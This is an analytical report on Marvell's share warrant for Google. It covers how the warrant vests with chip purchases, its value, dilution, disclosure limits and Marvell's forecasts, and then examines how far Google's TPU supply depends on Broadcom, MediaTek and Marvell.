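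Google can also inspect Marvell's books and its accountants' work papers to check the figures. These are strong rights for a customer, but a dispute would rarely be worth much to either side, because disagreeing over $50 million of revenue would usually only delay a step until later purchases made up the difference.

### What one step is worth

If Google exercises a step as soon as it vests, its gain is:

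value of one step = 240,042 × (share price − $206.58)

Futurum treats this gain as a rebate on the $500 million of purchases that earned it. The rebate is 1.1% at about $230, the share price soon after Marvell disclosed the deal, and 5.9% at the June high of $329.88.

Marvell's share price has changed a lot since August. In October Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum, an optical components company, for 4.5 Marvell shares per Lumentum share. According to EconoTimes' *Marvell Market Value Falls $140 Billion, Cutting Lumentum Deal's Implied Value* (2026), those 4.5 shares were worth $1,132 on 28 October and about $657 in early December, or roughly $252 and then $146 per Marvell share. InTickers' *Marvell Technology, Inc. (MRVL) Stock Analysis* gives a price of $161.45 for 4 December.

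| Marvell share price | Gain from one step | Share of the $500 million spent | Gain from 20 steps ($10 billion spent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $161.45 (4 December 2026) | None | 0% | None |
| $230 (after the disclosure) | $5.6 million | 1.1% | $112 million |
| $252 (28 October 2026) | $10.8 million | 2.2% | $216 million |
| $329.88 (June 2026 high) | $29.6 million | 5.9% | $592 million |

When Marvell's share price is below $206.58, Google would do better to buy shares on the open market, but the right still has value because the price has until August 2033 to recover. The standard Black-Scholes formula estimates that value from the current price, the exercise price, the time left, interest rates and volatility (how widely the share price swings). With a price of $161.45, an interest rate of 4% and annual volatility of 50%, the right to buy one share is worth about $79. A step vested today would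 be worth about $19 million, or 3.8% of the purchases that triggered it.

That is a rough estimate, but 50% isn't an extreme assumption for this company. The shares ranged from $61 to $330 over the previous 52 weeks (Diaz, 2026, *Marvell Gave Google a $12 Billion Stock Warrant. Here's What It Means*). Futurum's 1.1% leaves out the value of the remaining time, so it probably understates what Google gets from an early step, though a step that vests in late 2032 will have only months to run.

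### Turning the right into shares

Google can pay the exercise price in cash, or it can give up some of the shares instead. In this cashless exercise, it receives:

shares received = shares exercised × (average price − $206.58) ÷ average price

The average covers the previous 30 trading days, weighted by the number of shares traded at each price. If it is $230, one step gives Google about 24,400 shares, worth the same $5.6 million as before, without any cash payment. If the average is above $206.58 when the warrant expires, any vested shares that Google hasn't yet bought convert this way automatically.

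How much of Marvell Google might own depends heavily on how it pays for the shares. If all the shares vested and Google paid cash, it would hold about 6.3% of the company, based on the August share count. (Futurum's figure of about 7% compares the new shares with the existing ones.) With a cashless exercise at $230, it would hold about 6 million shares, or 0.7%. Verdict (2026) reported that the arrangement would make Google one of Marvell's largest shareholders, but Google would first have to buy an enormous volume of chips, then choose to buy the shares and keep them. Diaz went further, writing in a heading that Google "just became" a major stakeholder, but in August none of the shares had vested, and the warrant carries no votes or dividends until Google exercises it.

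Google also can't exercise the warrant if that would take its holding above 4.999% of Marvell, or about 46 million shares at the August share count. This limit is just under the 5% at which US rules require investors to disclose a stake. Google can raise the limit by giving Marvell about two months' notice.

The warrant has to stay within Google's corporate group unless Marvell agrees otherwise. Once Google has bought shares, it can sell them, apart from the small group locked up until Kestrel qualifies or November 2027. Each day, it can sell no more than 10% of the stock's average daily trading volume over the previous ten trading days. If an average of 20 million Marvell shares traded each day, Google could sell 2 million a day and would need 30 trading days to sell the full 59 million. The limit protects other shareholders from sudden heavy selling, but it doesn't apply to an underwritten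 public offering or a block trade, in which a buyer takes a large number of shares at once.

A takeover of Marvell wouldn't speed up vesting. If another company bought Marvell for $300 a share in cash, Google could collect $93.42 on each vested share, the difference between that price and the exercise price. The new owner would take over the rest of the warrant, and Google would still have to buy chips to earn it. The new owner's earlier products wouldn't count toward vesting, so if Broadcom bought Marvell, for example, the TPUs it was already selling to Google would be excluded.

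The Lumentum deal shouldn't trigger these terms. They apply to a merger in which another party acquires at least half of Marvell, and Lumentum's shareholders would own only about 33% of the combined company, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*.

### Does Google have to buy anything?

The warrant does not oblige Google to buy any chips or shares. In its 8-K, Marvell describes the purchases that lead to vesting as "discretionary". The companies also agreed that Google's only liability under the warrant is the exercise price, which it owes only if it chooses to exercise. If Google never bought another custom chip from Marvell, it would keep the right to buy the 1.36 million shares that vest with time, and its right to buy the others would expire.

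Neither of the two large figures in the coverage, $120 billion and $12.2 billion, is therefore a commitment. Google would have to buy $120 billion of chips, in 240 steps of $500 million, for all the shares to vest. It could then pay Marvell $12.2 billion in cash for all 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each, or choose a cashless exercise and not pay that sum.

The $120 billion isn't a realistic forecast of Google's purchases. Spread over six and a half years, it comes to about $18.5 billion a year, while Marvell's entire revenue is about $12.6 billion a year at the rate of the latest quarter EconoTimes reported. Google's purchases would also start well below that average, so later purchases would have to exceed it. If Google had bought $10 billion of chips by the end of January 2029, it would need to buy $27.5 billion in each of the remaining four years. If it bought a steady $5 billion a year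 from the start, which would still be a very large program, 65 of the warrant's 240 steps would vest.

Futurum suggests that the companies set the ceiling this high so that shares would keep vesting for as long as the relationship lasted. That is plausible, since Google would earn no further reward after passing a lower ceiling. Futurum accurately calls the warrant "an option against commitments Google has not made", but this contradicts its earlier claim that the agreement turns the outlook for Marvell's custom chips into "named, metered revenue".

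The unpublished July agreement could contain minimum orders or cancellation fees for particular chips. But Futurum notes that the 8-K discloses no minimum purchase, and the word "discretionary" suggests that Google has not already promised to buy. Google still faces commercial pressure to do so. Once it has paid for a chip's development and designed its servers around it, switching to another supplier means a delay and paying for engineering again.

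### What each company gets from it

Google gets a discount that grows with Marvell's share price. If its orders help Marvell's shares rise, Google recovers part of what it spent. It also gets a second source of custom chips, which should help it negotiate prices with Broadcom. It can still move a program elsewhere for the next generation.

The warrant gives Google a fairly weak reason to choose Marvell. Google won't spend $500 million on chips it doesn't need to gain $5.6 million, or even $30 million, but the gain may matter more if Marvell and a competitor are within a few percent of each other on price. Google will also earn some of the reward on purchases it would have made anyway, because the warrant covers programs Marvell had already won.

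Marvell's shares rose by roughly 10% on the disclosure, according to Futurum, adding about $18 billion to the company's market value. They have since fallen well below that level. One weakness of paying a customer with warrants is that the reward shrinks when the share price falls, which may be when Marvell most needs Google's orders.

Marvell's other shareholders bear the cost. *Marvell Rises 3% After Monday's 7% Drop* (Moadel, 2026) lists the warrant among several things that could dilute their holdings. If Google bought every share under the warrant for cash, someone who owned 1% of Marvell would end up with about 0.94%. At the June high in Marvell's share price, Google would gain about $7.3 billion on the full warrant, but only after buying $120 billion of chips. Marvell (2026) reported a gross margin of 53.1% for the quarter that ended on 1 August. At that margin, $500 million of sales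 leaves $266 million of gross profit, and a $29.6 million gain for Google equals 11% of it. The proportion would be higher for custom chips, which usually have lower margins, but Marvell could bear the expense if the alternative were losing the business.

### Is it a hidden discount?

One objection to deals like this is that a supplier can use its shares to lower its prices without appearing to. Economically, the warrant is a discount, and the companies treat it as one for tax purposes. They agreed to count Google's first payments for chips as payment for the warrant, up to the warrant's market value on the day Marvell issued it. If that value were $1 billion, the first $1 billion Google paid would count as payment for the warrant rather than for chips. Futurum's statement that Google "paid nothing" for the warrant is true only in the sense that Google paid no separate price for it.

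The discount is partly visible to investors, because US accounting rules generally require a company to subtract the value of shares it gives a customer from the revenue it reports. Under the warrant's terms, Marvell adds that deduction back when it counts Google's purchases. If Marvell billed Google $500 million and deducted $15 million for the warrant, it would report $485 million of revenue, but Google would get credit for the full $500 million. Investors can't easily see the final cost, because the accounting normally uses the warrant's estimated value at the start, while Google's gain depends on the share price years later.

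A more serious objection, that some of these deals are circular, is weak when applied to the Google warrant. In a circular deal, a supplier gives a customer money or shares, the customer uses them to pay for the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the sales as growth. The demand may then depend on what the supplier gives away. Google, however, gets no cash from Marvell, can easily pay for chips from its other business, and would gain nothing by exercising the warrant at December's prices.

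The objection is stronger against AMD's October 2025 warrant for OpenAI, the deal Futurum calls the template. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI accelerators, gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million shares at one cent each. The shares vest as OpenAI deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. If AMD's and Marvell's shares both traded at $200, OpenAI's fully vested warrant would be worth $32 billion, while Google would gain nothing by exercising its own. OpenAI could sell its AMD shares to help pay for more AMD chips, and unlike Google it has no large, profitable older business to draw on.

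Unlike Marvell, AMD protected its other shareholders by also tying vesting to its share price, which has to reach certain targets before OpenAI can collect all its shares. Google's shares vest in steps that depend only on its purchases. But Google profits from the warrant only if Marvell's share price rises above $206.58, while each AMD share is worth almost its full market price to OpenAI as soon as it vests.

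### Can the public follow Google's spending?

The warrant requires Marvell to send Google quarterly revenue notices, but neither company has to publish them. The warrant therefore doesn't provide for the quarterly reading of Google's purchases that Futurum says investors will get from the vesting schedule, which it calls "a public meter."

The companies also agreed that neither would reveal anything new about the warrant or the commercial agreement without the other's consent, except where the law or accounting rules require it. If a regulator asks for the commercial agreement, Marvell has to try to persuade the regulator that publication isn't necessary. The companies agreed in advance that Marvell would announce the deal through an 8-K, which explains why there was no press release. The confidentiality terms may also be why Murphy avoided naming Google on the August call.

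Investors may still be able to estimate Google's purchases, because Marvell might have to report the number of vested shares in its financial statements. If it reported 1,640,601 vested shares on 28 February 2027, for example, 680,433 of them would have vested through the passage of time, leaving 960,168, or exactly four steps. Google's qualifying purchases since August 2026 would therefore be between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The calculation would be much harder if Marvell reported only the warrant's effect on its revenue, or combined the warrant with those it already had outstanding for 5.2 million shares.

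Google's disclosures are unlikely to provide the missing information while the 4.999% limit keeps its holding below the reporting threshold. Even an exact count of the steps would cover only custom chips Marvell had already delivered, leaving out the standard chips Google buys from Marvell and any orders not yet shipped.

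## What has the agreement brought Marvell so far?

By early December 2026, the agreement had raised expectations for Marvell but brought in very little revenue that outsiders could identify. Murphy expects the bigger effect from fiscal 2029, which begins in February 2028.

### The share price

Marvell's shares rose on Monday, 20 April, the first trading day after The Information's report. They then fell back as JPMorgan disputed that Marvell had won Google's TPU business.

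The August filing had a larger effect. SiliconANGLE reported that the shares gained 9.8% on 19 August and closed at $237. That added about $18 billion to the company's value. If Marvell keeps 25 cents of profit from each dollar Google spends, it would need $72 billion of sales to Google to earn $18 billion, and most of that money would arrive years from now. Either investors were counting on a lot of purchases that Google hasn't promised, or they took the agreement as a good sign for Marvell's business with other customers too.

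On 27 August Marvell reported record quarterly revenue and raised its forecasts, but its shares fell that evening (Wheatley, 2026, *Marvell's stock sinks despite earnings beat and strong guidance*). Some investors may have hoped Google's orders would arrive sooner. On that day's call, Harlan Sur of JPMorgan told Murphy that he had expected them to start showing up in fiscal 2028.

The shares rose again on 6 October, when Marvell held an investor day in New York. They were up about 7% in early trading and Broadcom's were up about 4%, according to KSL's *Marvell raises 2028 revenue forecast on strong AI data center demand* (2026), a Reuters story. Investors that morning evidently didn't think Marvell's growth had to come at Broadcom's expense.

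By 4 December Marvell's shares were at $161.45, about 25% below their level just before the August disclosure. Google probably had little to do with the fall, since the shares were still at about $252 on 28 October and most of the drop came after Marvell announced the Lumentum deal on 2 November.

### What Marvell expected before the agreement

Marvell set its main target for custom chips well before it signed with Google. In May it told investors that this business would bring in more than $10 billion in fiscal 2029 (Burke, 2026, *Marvell Q1 FY 2027 Raises Full-Year Outlook on AI Data Center Demand*). Murphy said in August that Marvell had already been discussing $8 billion to $10 billion as early as April 2024.

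The forecasts from May imply a steep rise. The amounts below for fiscal 2027 and 2028 are minimums, calculated from Marvell's growth rates and the roughly $1.5 billion it made from custom chips in fiscal 2026.

| Fiscal year | Result, or forecast as of May 2026 | Custom chip revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Doubled | About $1.5 billion |
| 2027 | Up more than 20% | More than $1.8 billion |
| 2028 | More than double | More than $3.6 billion |
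| 2029 | More than $10 billion | More than $10 billion |

If Marvell only just met the forecast for fiscal 2028, it would have to nearly triple its custom revenue the following year. Sur put the fiscal 2028 figure at $5 billion to $6 billion, which would make the growth needed the year after much easier to achieve. Murphy neither confirmed nor rejected that estimate and said only that he hadn't "capped" the growth.

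Burke writes that Marvell's 2029 target rests on estimates of the market's size and of Marvell's share, so it isn't a total of orders. Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Bank of America 2026 Global Technology Conference summary* gives the low end as $8 billion, or 20% of the $40 billion market Marvell had forecast for main accelerators alone. Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) 2026 Evercore Global TMT Conference summary* (2026) adds a projection of $3 billion by 2028 for attach chips. The two figures add up to $11 billion, the top of the range Sur quoted in August.

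Google's spending would probably approach the warrant's $120 billion maximum only if Marvell supplied a main accelerator in large numbers. The maximum averages $18.5 billion a year from Google alone, six times the $3 billion for attach chips across all customers. Murphy says Marvell's past projections for attach chips have been too low, but they would have to be extraordinarily low for Google to spend that much on supporting chips alone.

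### What changed in August

Marvell's targets through fiscal 2028 already included the Google programs, and Murphy said on the August call that "the big impact" would come in fiscal 2029 and beyond, according to the Benzinga transcript.

Marvell did raise its forecast for total revenue on the same call, from nearly $11.5 billion to about $12 billion for fiscal 2027 and from about $16.5 billion to about $18 billion for fiscal 2028. The increase came eight days after Marvell disclosed the agreement, but Murphy attributed only part of the extra $1.5 billion in fiscal 2028 to custom chips and said that optical links and switches for connecting accelerators contributed the most.

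Murphy was much less precise about later years. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research pointed out that the warrant's maximum would be like adding another Marvell, at its fiscal 2028 size, every year. Murphy agreed with the arithmetic and called the total "a monster number", but said all the programs would have to reach their maximum to get there. He said analysts should expect more custom revenue from fiscal 2029 than they had assumed before the warrant, but declined to say how much more.

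Futurum's *Marvell Q2 FY 2027* (2026) concludes that Marvell's custom business is "shifting from validation to execution at scale". That is reasonable for the business as a whole, which already sells chips in volume, but premature for the new Google programs, some of which are only potential projects.

### The October forecast

Murphy had promised that the investor day would show a range of outcomes and put the warrant in context. There, Marvell raised its fiscal 2028 forecast again, to about $20 billion, and predicted revenue of $70 billion to $90 billion for fiscal 2031. KSL reports that the average forecast from four analysts for fiscal 2031 had been $46.85 billion.

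Marvell would have to grow about 59% a year to get from $20 billion to the middle of the range in three years. It expected to grow about 45% in fiscal 2027, when it was much smaller.

The Reuters story mentions the Google agreement only as background and doesn't attribute any of the new forecast range to it. The headline of Quartr's summary of the event attributes the forecast to growth in "AI connectivity", meaning the links and switches between chips. Even if Google spent $18.5 billion in fiscal 2031, that would be only 21% to 26% of the forecast revenue. Marvell's range spans $20 billion, more than that entire amount, so it is too broad to show how much Marvell expects from Google.

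### The December results

Marvell reported revenue of $3.16 billion on 1 December, 51.9% more than a year earlier but only $10 million above the middle of its own forecast. For the next quarter it predicted adjusted earnings of $1.38 to $1.56 a share, above the average analyst estimate of $1.36, according to EconoTimes.

At the margins, costs and tax rate Marvell gave in August, the middle of that range implies revenue of about $3.9 billion. That would bring the fiscal year to about $12.2 billion, slightly above the August outlook. Marvell is therefore growing about as fast as it said it would, but total revenue doesn't show how much of the growth comes from Google.

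Google's purchases had very probably not vested any shares by the end of October. The first step requires $500 million of qualifying purchases since 1 August, and the December results cover roughly the first three months of that period. If custom chips bring in about $1.8 billion to $2 billion over the full fiscal year, an average quarter brings in $450 million to $500 million from all customers combined, including Amazon and Microsoft. Marvell expected custom sales to rise sharply in the second half of the year, but Google would still have had to account for most of the quarter's custom sales to reach $500 million by the end of October. The shares that vested on 18 November depended only on time.

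### The $115 billion merger

The $115 billion deal that appears on some investor sites is Marvell's purchase of Lumentum, which the two companies announced on 2 November. CBS News' *Marvell Technology to buy Lumentum in $115 billion AI connectivity deal* (2026) and Marvell's list of press releases confirm this. Based on 28 October prices, the offer was 23.9% above Lumentum's share price, according to Semiconductor Today.

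The companies expected to complete the merger in the first half of 2028. They first need approval from shareholders and regulators, as Move the Needle's *Marvell agrees $115 billion Lumentum acquisition to expand AI connectivity* (2026) explains. Murphy would remain chairman and chief executive.

Lumentum makes lasers, optical modules, and switches that direct light from one fiber to another. It doesn't design custom processors, so the merger doesn't directly affect the chips Marvell is developing for Google. It could give Marvell more products to sell to Google, which uses optical switches to connect groups of TPUs. But sales of standard optical parts wouldn't normally count toward the warrant.

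The timing is a bigger concern because the first half of 2028 falls mostly in fiscal 2029, when Murphy expects the Google programs to start contributing much more. Marvell would be trying to bring several new custom chips into volume production while absorbing a company whose shareholders will own a third of the combined business.

### What the growth costs

Custom chips earn a lower gross margin than Marvell's standard products, because a large customer that pays for its own design can negotiate hard on price. Murphy said the Google business would have the usual margins for custom work.

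Marvell's adjusted gross margin was 58.9% in the quarter it reported in August, and it forecast a lower margin of 57.5% to 58.5% for the next one. Dan Durn, the chief financial officer, said the product mix was the main reason, with custom sales rising strongly. At the midpoint of the forecast, the margin would fall by 0.9 percentage points, which on revenue of $3.15 billion would reduce quarterly gross profit by about $28 million.

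Marvell doesn't publish separate margins for custom chips, but a hypothetical example shows how selling more of them could lower its overall margin. If custom chips earned a 45% margin and everything else earned 62%, the overall margin would be 58.9% with custom chips at 18% of sales, 57.9% at 24%, and 53.5% at half. Marvell would still make more money in total if the custom sales were additional, but it would keep less of each dollar of revenue as profit.

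Gross margin somewhat understates how profitable custom chips are, though. Customers share the cost of designing their chips, and Quartr notes that Marvell records their payments as a reduction in operating expenses. The payments therefore raise operating profit but not gross margin. Marvell expected its adjusted operating margin to rise from 36.6% to at least 38% by the end of the fiscal year, even as its gross margin slipped, because revenue was growing much faster than its other costs.

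The October forecast leaves little room for weaker profit margins. It included earnings of more than $30 a share in fiscal 2031. With today's roughly 921 million shares, that is about $27.6 billion, or 31% to 39% of the forecast revenue, compared with about 32% in the August quarter. Unless Marvell reaches the top of its revenue range, it would have to keep a larger share of revenue as profit while selling many more low-margin chips.

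To support its growth, Marvell also plans to pay suppliers about $1 billion in advance during fiscal 2027 to reserve manufacturing capacity. It will deduct the money from later bills for materials. Marvell had announced these payments by the end of May, two months before it signed with Google, so they support its whole business, not just this agreement. At the August quarter's rate, its operations would take about five months to generate that much cash. If customers postponed their orders, Marvell would have tied up the money in capacity it didn't yet need.

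### Few customers, and repeated decisions

Marvell's management told investors in June that the custom business was highly diversified, with many accelerators and attach chips, according to Quartr. Burke reports that Marvell expects more than ten attach programs to reach higher volumes in fiscal 2028. Having many programs reduces the damage if any one chip fails or arrives late.

But the number of chips is a poor guide to the number of customers. Only a handful of companies build data centers large enough to justify their own chips, and several of Marvell's programs may belong to the same one. A single customer cutting its spending could delay an accelerator, a network controller and a memory controller together. Google could become that important a customer fairly quickly. At $5 billion a year, its business would be a quarter of the revenue Marvell forecasts for fiscal 2028.

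In the short run, the agreement may make Marvell less dependent on any one company. Burke describes a single "flagship" accelerator program as the leading source of custom growth in fiscal 2027. In August, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked about another large accelerator, for an unnamed customer, which he expected to bring in $600 million to $700 million in its first year. With substantial sales to Google as well, Marvell could better withstand the loss of either program.

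Marvell says many of its programs span several generations, and Futurum thinks this could make revenue more predictable. A customer that already uses Marvell's designs has good reasons to stay, but it can compare suppliers with each new generation. Google added MediaTek to the TPU program alongside Broadcom at one such point. The last two generations came a year apart, so Google may make several such choices before the warrant stops counting purchases in January 2033.

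Marvell would keep some of its investment if it lost a program, because it builds its custom chips from circuits and software that it can adapt for other buyers, even when Google controls sales of the finished chip. Murphy said that several large cloud companies were deploying Marvell's CXL memory technology in "extremely high volumes", partly because memory was scarce. Marvell would lose more if the program were for a main accelerator, because it would have designed much of that chip around Google's architecture, and a replacement customer would need a different one.

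## Has Google become less dependent on Broadcom?

Google has become somewhat less dependent on Broadcom, mainly because of MediaTek. MediaTek's first TPUs began shipping in September 2026 and should make up a large part of Google's orders in 2027. Marvell has made little visible difference so far. Google has signed a new long-term agreement with Broadcom, and it will probably pay Broadcom more each year even as Broadcom's share of the work shrinks.

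Broadcom still supplies Google's TPUs, but since the eighth generation it has shared the work with MediaTek. Broadcom has worked on TPUs since the first generation, which Google put into its data centers in 2015, and for about a decade no other outside company had a comparable role. In September 2023 The Information reported that Google executives had discussed dropping Broadcom by 2027, after a dispute over the price of the chips. Google replied that it saw no change in the relationship.

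### What Google and Broadcom signed in April 2026

Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 6 April, describes two agreements with Google. Under a "Long Term Agreement", Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of Google's custom TPUs. Under a "Supply Assurance Agreement", it will supply networking and other components for Google's next-generation AI racks "through up to 2031".

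The filing also says that Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, will get access through Broadcom to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU-based computing capacity starting in 2027. The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they draw. Broadcom warned that Anthropic's use of this capacity depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success".

Broadcom didn't disclose whether Google may use other suppliers, how many chips Google has to buy, what they cost, or how many generations the first agreement covers. The second agreement could end before 2031, because Broadcom described it as running "up to" that year. Broadcom reported the agreements under the heading "Other Events", which doesn't require a company to describe a contract's terms.

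On Broadcom's earnings call on 3 June, Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis asked whether the agreement fixed an amount or a share of Google's business. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, replied that Google's commitment was "very substantial in dollars", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. He also said that Broadcom would like to win every TPU design but expected "some diversity of sources", because Google's need for computing was growing so fast.

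That answer suggests that Google committed to a sum of money rather than a percentage. If so, it can spend any amount above that sum with other suppliers without breaking the agreement.

The investment bank Macquarie took Tan's answer as a concession that Broadcom was losing part of the TPU business. TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) went further, stating in its headline that Broadcom had admitted losing TPU orders. Tan didn't name any order that Broadcom had lost. Still, his tone had changed since March, when he spoke only of even stronger demand for the next generations of TPU, as quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*.

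On 2 September he was more specific, saying he planned to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year under the Google agreement for the next several years, according to the call transcript in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. That should mean at least $20 billion a year. This is only a plan, though, and Broadcom has never published a minimum that Google must buy.

### Who designs the main TPUs?

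Dependence can mean several things, at least four of which can be roughly checked: who designs the main TPUs, how units and money are split among suppliers, whether Google can move a design to another supplier, and who controls the scarce manufacturing and packaging capacity.

Broadcom was Google's partner on Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. Tan said in September that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the eighth-generation TPU 8i and that MediaTek had the 8t. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes the same words, so a transcription error is unlikely.

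Most trade reports said the opposite. Tan's statement is much better evidence because Broadcom knows which chip it is shipping. Counterpoint Research had also already linked MediaTek to the 8t. Broadcom's work is therefore presumably in the 8i Max too, and MediaTek's in the 8tx.

Broadcom kept the chip that Google designed for inference, the fastest-growing part of AI computing, but lost the one designed for large-scale training. This is a real loss because Broadcom had previously worked on both kinds of job, but its remaining role is hardly minor.

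Reports about later generations favor MediaTek. Trade accounts link it to Humufish, to Triggerfish in the ninth generation, and to Icefish in the tenth. Wccftech says Triggerfish will combine a general-purpose processor and the compute die in one package. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Jay Liu, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, reported that the tenth generation would have several suppliers. (Jay Liu is not the Qianer Liu who broke the April story.) 郑 mentions a rumor that Google will also invite AMD to work on that generation.

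None of these accounts gives a codename for a future Broadcom TPU, but that may only mean that people who know about MediaTek's projects talk to reporters more. Tan says Google's growing demand in 2028 and 2029 will go to TPU generations that Google and Broadcom are developing now. He has reason to sound confident, but a claim about work in progress is harder to exaggerate than a forecast.

### How do the suppliers divide the units and the money?

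Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended on 2 August, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Custom accelerators made up 73% of it, or about $12.2 billion, and networking chips made up the rest. Six companies buy the accelerators, and Broadcom doesn't publish how much each one spends. Broadcom forecast AI chip revenue of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended around the start of November, $115 billion in fiscal 2027, and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

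MediaTek is far smaller but growing quickly. Its chief executive, Rick Tsai, expects its first AI accelerator to bring in about $16 billion in 2027, or roughly 20% of the custom AI accelerator market, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026).

MediaTek doesn't name the customer, but Tan has publicly identified the chip as a TPU. Jay Liu (2026) reports in *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* that MediaTek's second customer won't bring in revenue until 2028. The whole $16 billion should therefore come from the TPU program.

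Measured by chips delivered, Google's dependence on Broadcom barely changed in 2026. Nearly all of Google's new TPUs still came from Broadcom because MediaTek began shipping so late in the year. Google also needed many more TPUs; a TrendForce analyst told 郑 that Google's shipments of its own chips would rise by 70% to 80% in 2026 and make up around 70% of its AI servers.

It should fall noticeably in 2027. Tan's remarks put rough limits on how much Google will spend with Broadcom that year. The lower limit is the $20 billion implied by "multi-tens of billions". The upper limit is $57.5 billion, half of the $115 billion, because Tan expects Anthropic to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators.

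If MediaTek receives $16 billion from Google, it would have between 22% and 44% of its and Broadcom's combined revenue from Google. Their financial years don't match exactly, and either forecast could be wrong, but even 22% would be a large increase from almost nothing in 2025.

MediaTek's share of the chips is probably higher than its share of the revenue from them. According to Counterpoint, Google buys the HBM for MediaTek's TPUs itself, so MediaTek's revenue doesn't include that memory. Broadcom's revenue seems to include memory, since its finance chief, Amie Thuener, blamed a falling gross margin on the rising memory content of custom accelerators. CRN writes that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers, but that may refer to the ordinary memory in the rest of the server.

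There is no reliable public breakdown of TPU units by supplier, and revenue is a poor substitute when the price per chip is unknown. At a hypothetical $8,000 per TPU, MediaTek's $16 billion would mean 2 million chips, a third of the 6 million TPUs that Morgan Stanley had estimated for 2027. At a hypothetical $4,000, it would mean 4 million, or two thirds. Counterpoint forecasts that MediaTek will supply one in four custom AI server chips, but that figure covers the whole industry, not just TPUs.

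Broadcom's sales are also an imperfect measure of Google's dependence, because many of the TPUs it sells go to Anthropic. In September Tan expected Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of the 8i in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028, well above the 3.5 gigawatts in the April filing. Those orders would raise Broadcom's TPU revenue even if Google bought nothing more for its own data centers.

### A smaller share of a larger bill

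Google's spending on Broadcom can rise while Broadcom's share falls. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's total spending on custom chips | $20 billion | $60 billion | +$40 billion |
| Paid to Broadcom | $19 billion (95%) | $36 billion (60%) | +$17 billion |
| Paid to MediaTek | $1 billion (5%) | $18 billion (30%) | +$17 billion |
| Paid to Marvell | None | $6 billion (10%) | +$6 billion |

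Broadcom's sales to Google nearly double, but it gets less than half of Google's new spending, and its share of the total drops by 35 percentage points.

Google is less dependent on Broadcom in year 3 if dependence means how hard Broadcom would be to replace, but not if it means how much Google would lose. If Broadcom suddenly couldn't deliver in year 1, MediaTek would have to produce 20 times as much to fill the gap. In year 3, MediaTek and Marvell together would have to produce two and a half times as much, which is still impossible at short notice but a much smaller increase. However, Google would be missing $36 billion of chips instead of $19 billion, and by then it might have many more customers relying on them.

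If TPU shipments grow 75% in a year, the middle of TrendForce's range for 2026, Broadcom's share could fall from 100% to 57% even if it sold as many chips as before. Google could therefore add a supplier without buying less from Broadcom, and Broadcom could report record sales while its share fell.

### Can Google take a design elsewhere?

Google can't easily move a TPU from one partner to another once the design is under way, so its main chance to change partners is at the start of each new design.

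Tan thinks Broadcom will keep winning those choices. He cites its SerDes (the links between chips), its experience with HBM and SRAM, and its packaging, and calls them "very deep moats for any competitor to cross". He also says Broadcom has consistently taken TPUs from definition to production without redoing a tape-out.

As evidence, Tan said that Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, although work on the 8t had started earlier. The shipping order is well supported, since Broadcom's first production shipments came in the quarter that ended on 2 August and MediaTek gives September as the date of its own. Tan is the only source for the earlier start, and MediaTek is a competitor, but FUNDA's report of a failed MediaTek tape-out in 2025 is consistent with his account.

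One late chip is weak evidence of MediaTek's abilities, since a first TPU is the hardest. Its second project will be a better test. EconoTimes, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, puts that project's first tape-out in January 2027 and links it to the ninth-generation TPU. MediaTek says high-volume production is on track for the first quarter of 2028, though Liu reports that its management had to respond to rumors of a delay.

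Those dates also show how slowly Google could react to a problem. Even with a finished design, more than a year would pass between tape-out and volume production. If Broadcom failed on a chip in early 2027, Google could order more of an existing MediaTek TPU, but it couldn't get a replacement design into its data centers until 2028 at the earliest, and probably much later.

Google has reduced its dependence on Broadcom by making more of the chip itself. Because it now makes the compute die, it could in principle keep that die and switch suppliers for the input and output die next to it. The new supplier would have to match the connection between the two dies, and Google would have to retest the whole package. That would be a lot of work, but much less than starting over with a chip whose entire layout was done by one partner.

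Google also depends on Broadcom for networking, and the supply agreement may last until 2031. Some networking parts, such as Ethernet switches, should be easier to replace than a TPU because they follow a common standard and Marvell sells them too. But Broadcom tends to be early. Tan said in June that it had been shipping the industry's only 100-terabit switch for over a year, and by September it had sent a 200-terabit version to tape-out. Google may not want to change suppliers if the alternative is a generation behind.

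### Who controls the factory and packaging capacity?

A second design partner doesn't help Google much if both partners need the same packaging capacity. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines are sold out through 2027. TrendForce expects Broadcom's share of that capacity to rise from 13% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, mostly for TPUs, although Tom's Hardware had put it at about 15%.

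Broadcom says it has secured the supply it needs to meet its forecasts for 2027 and 2028. It is also opening its own plant in Singapore to make substrates, the bases on which chip packages are built, which have been another bottleneck. So for the next two years, Google needs Broadcom partly for its access to scarce supply.

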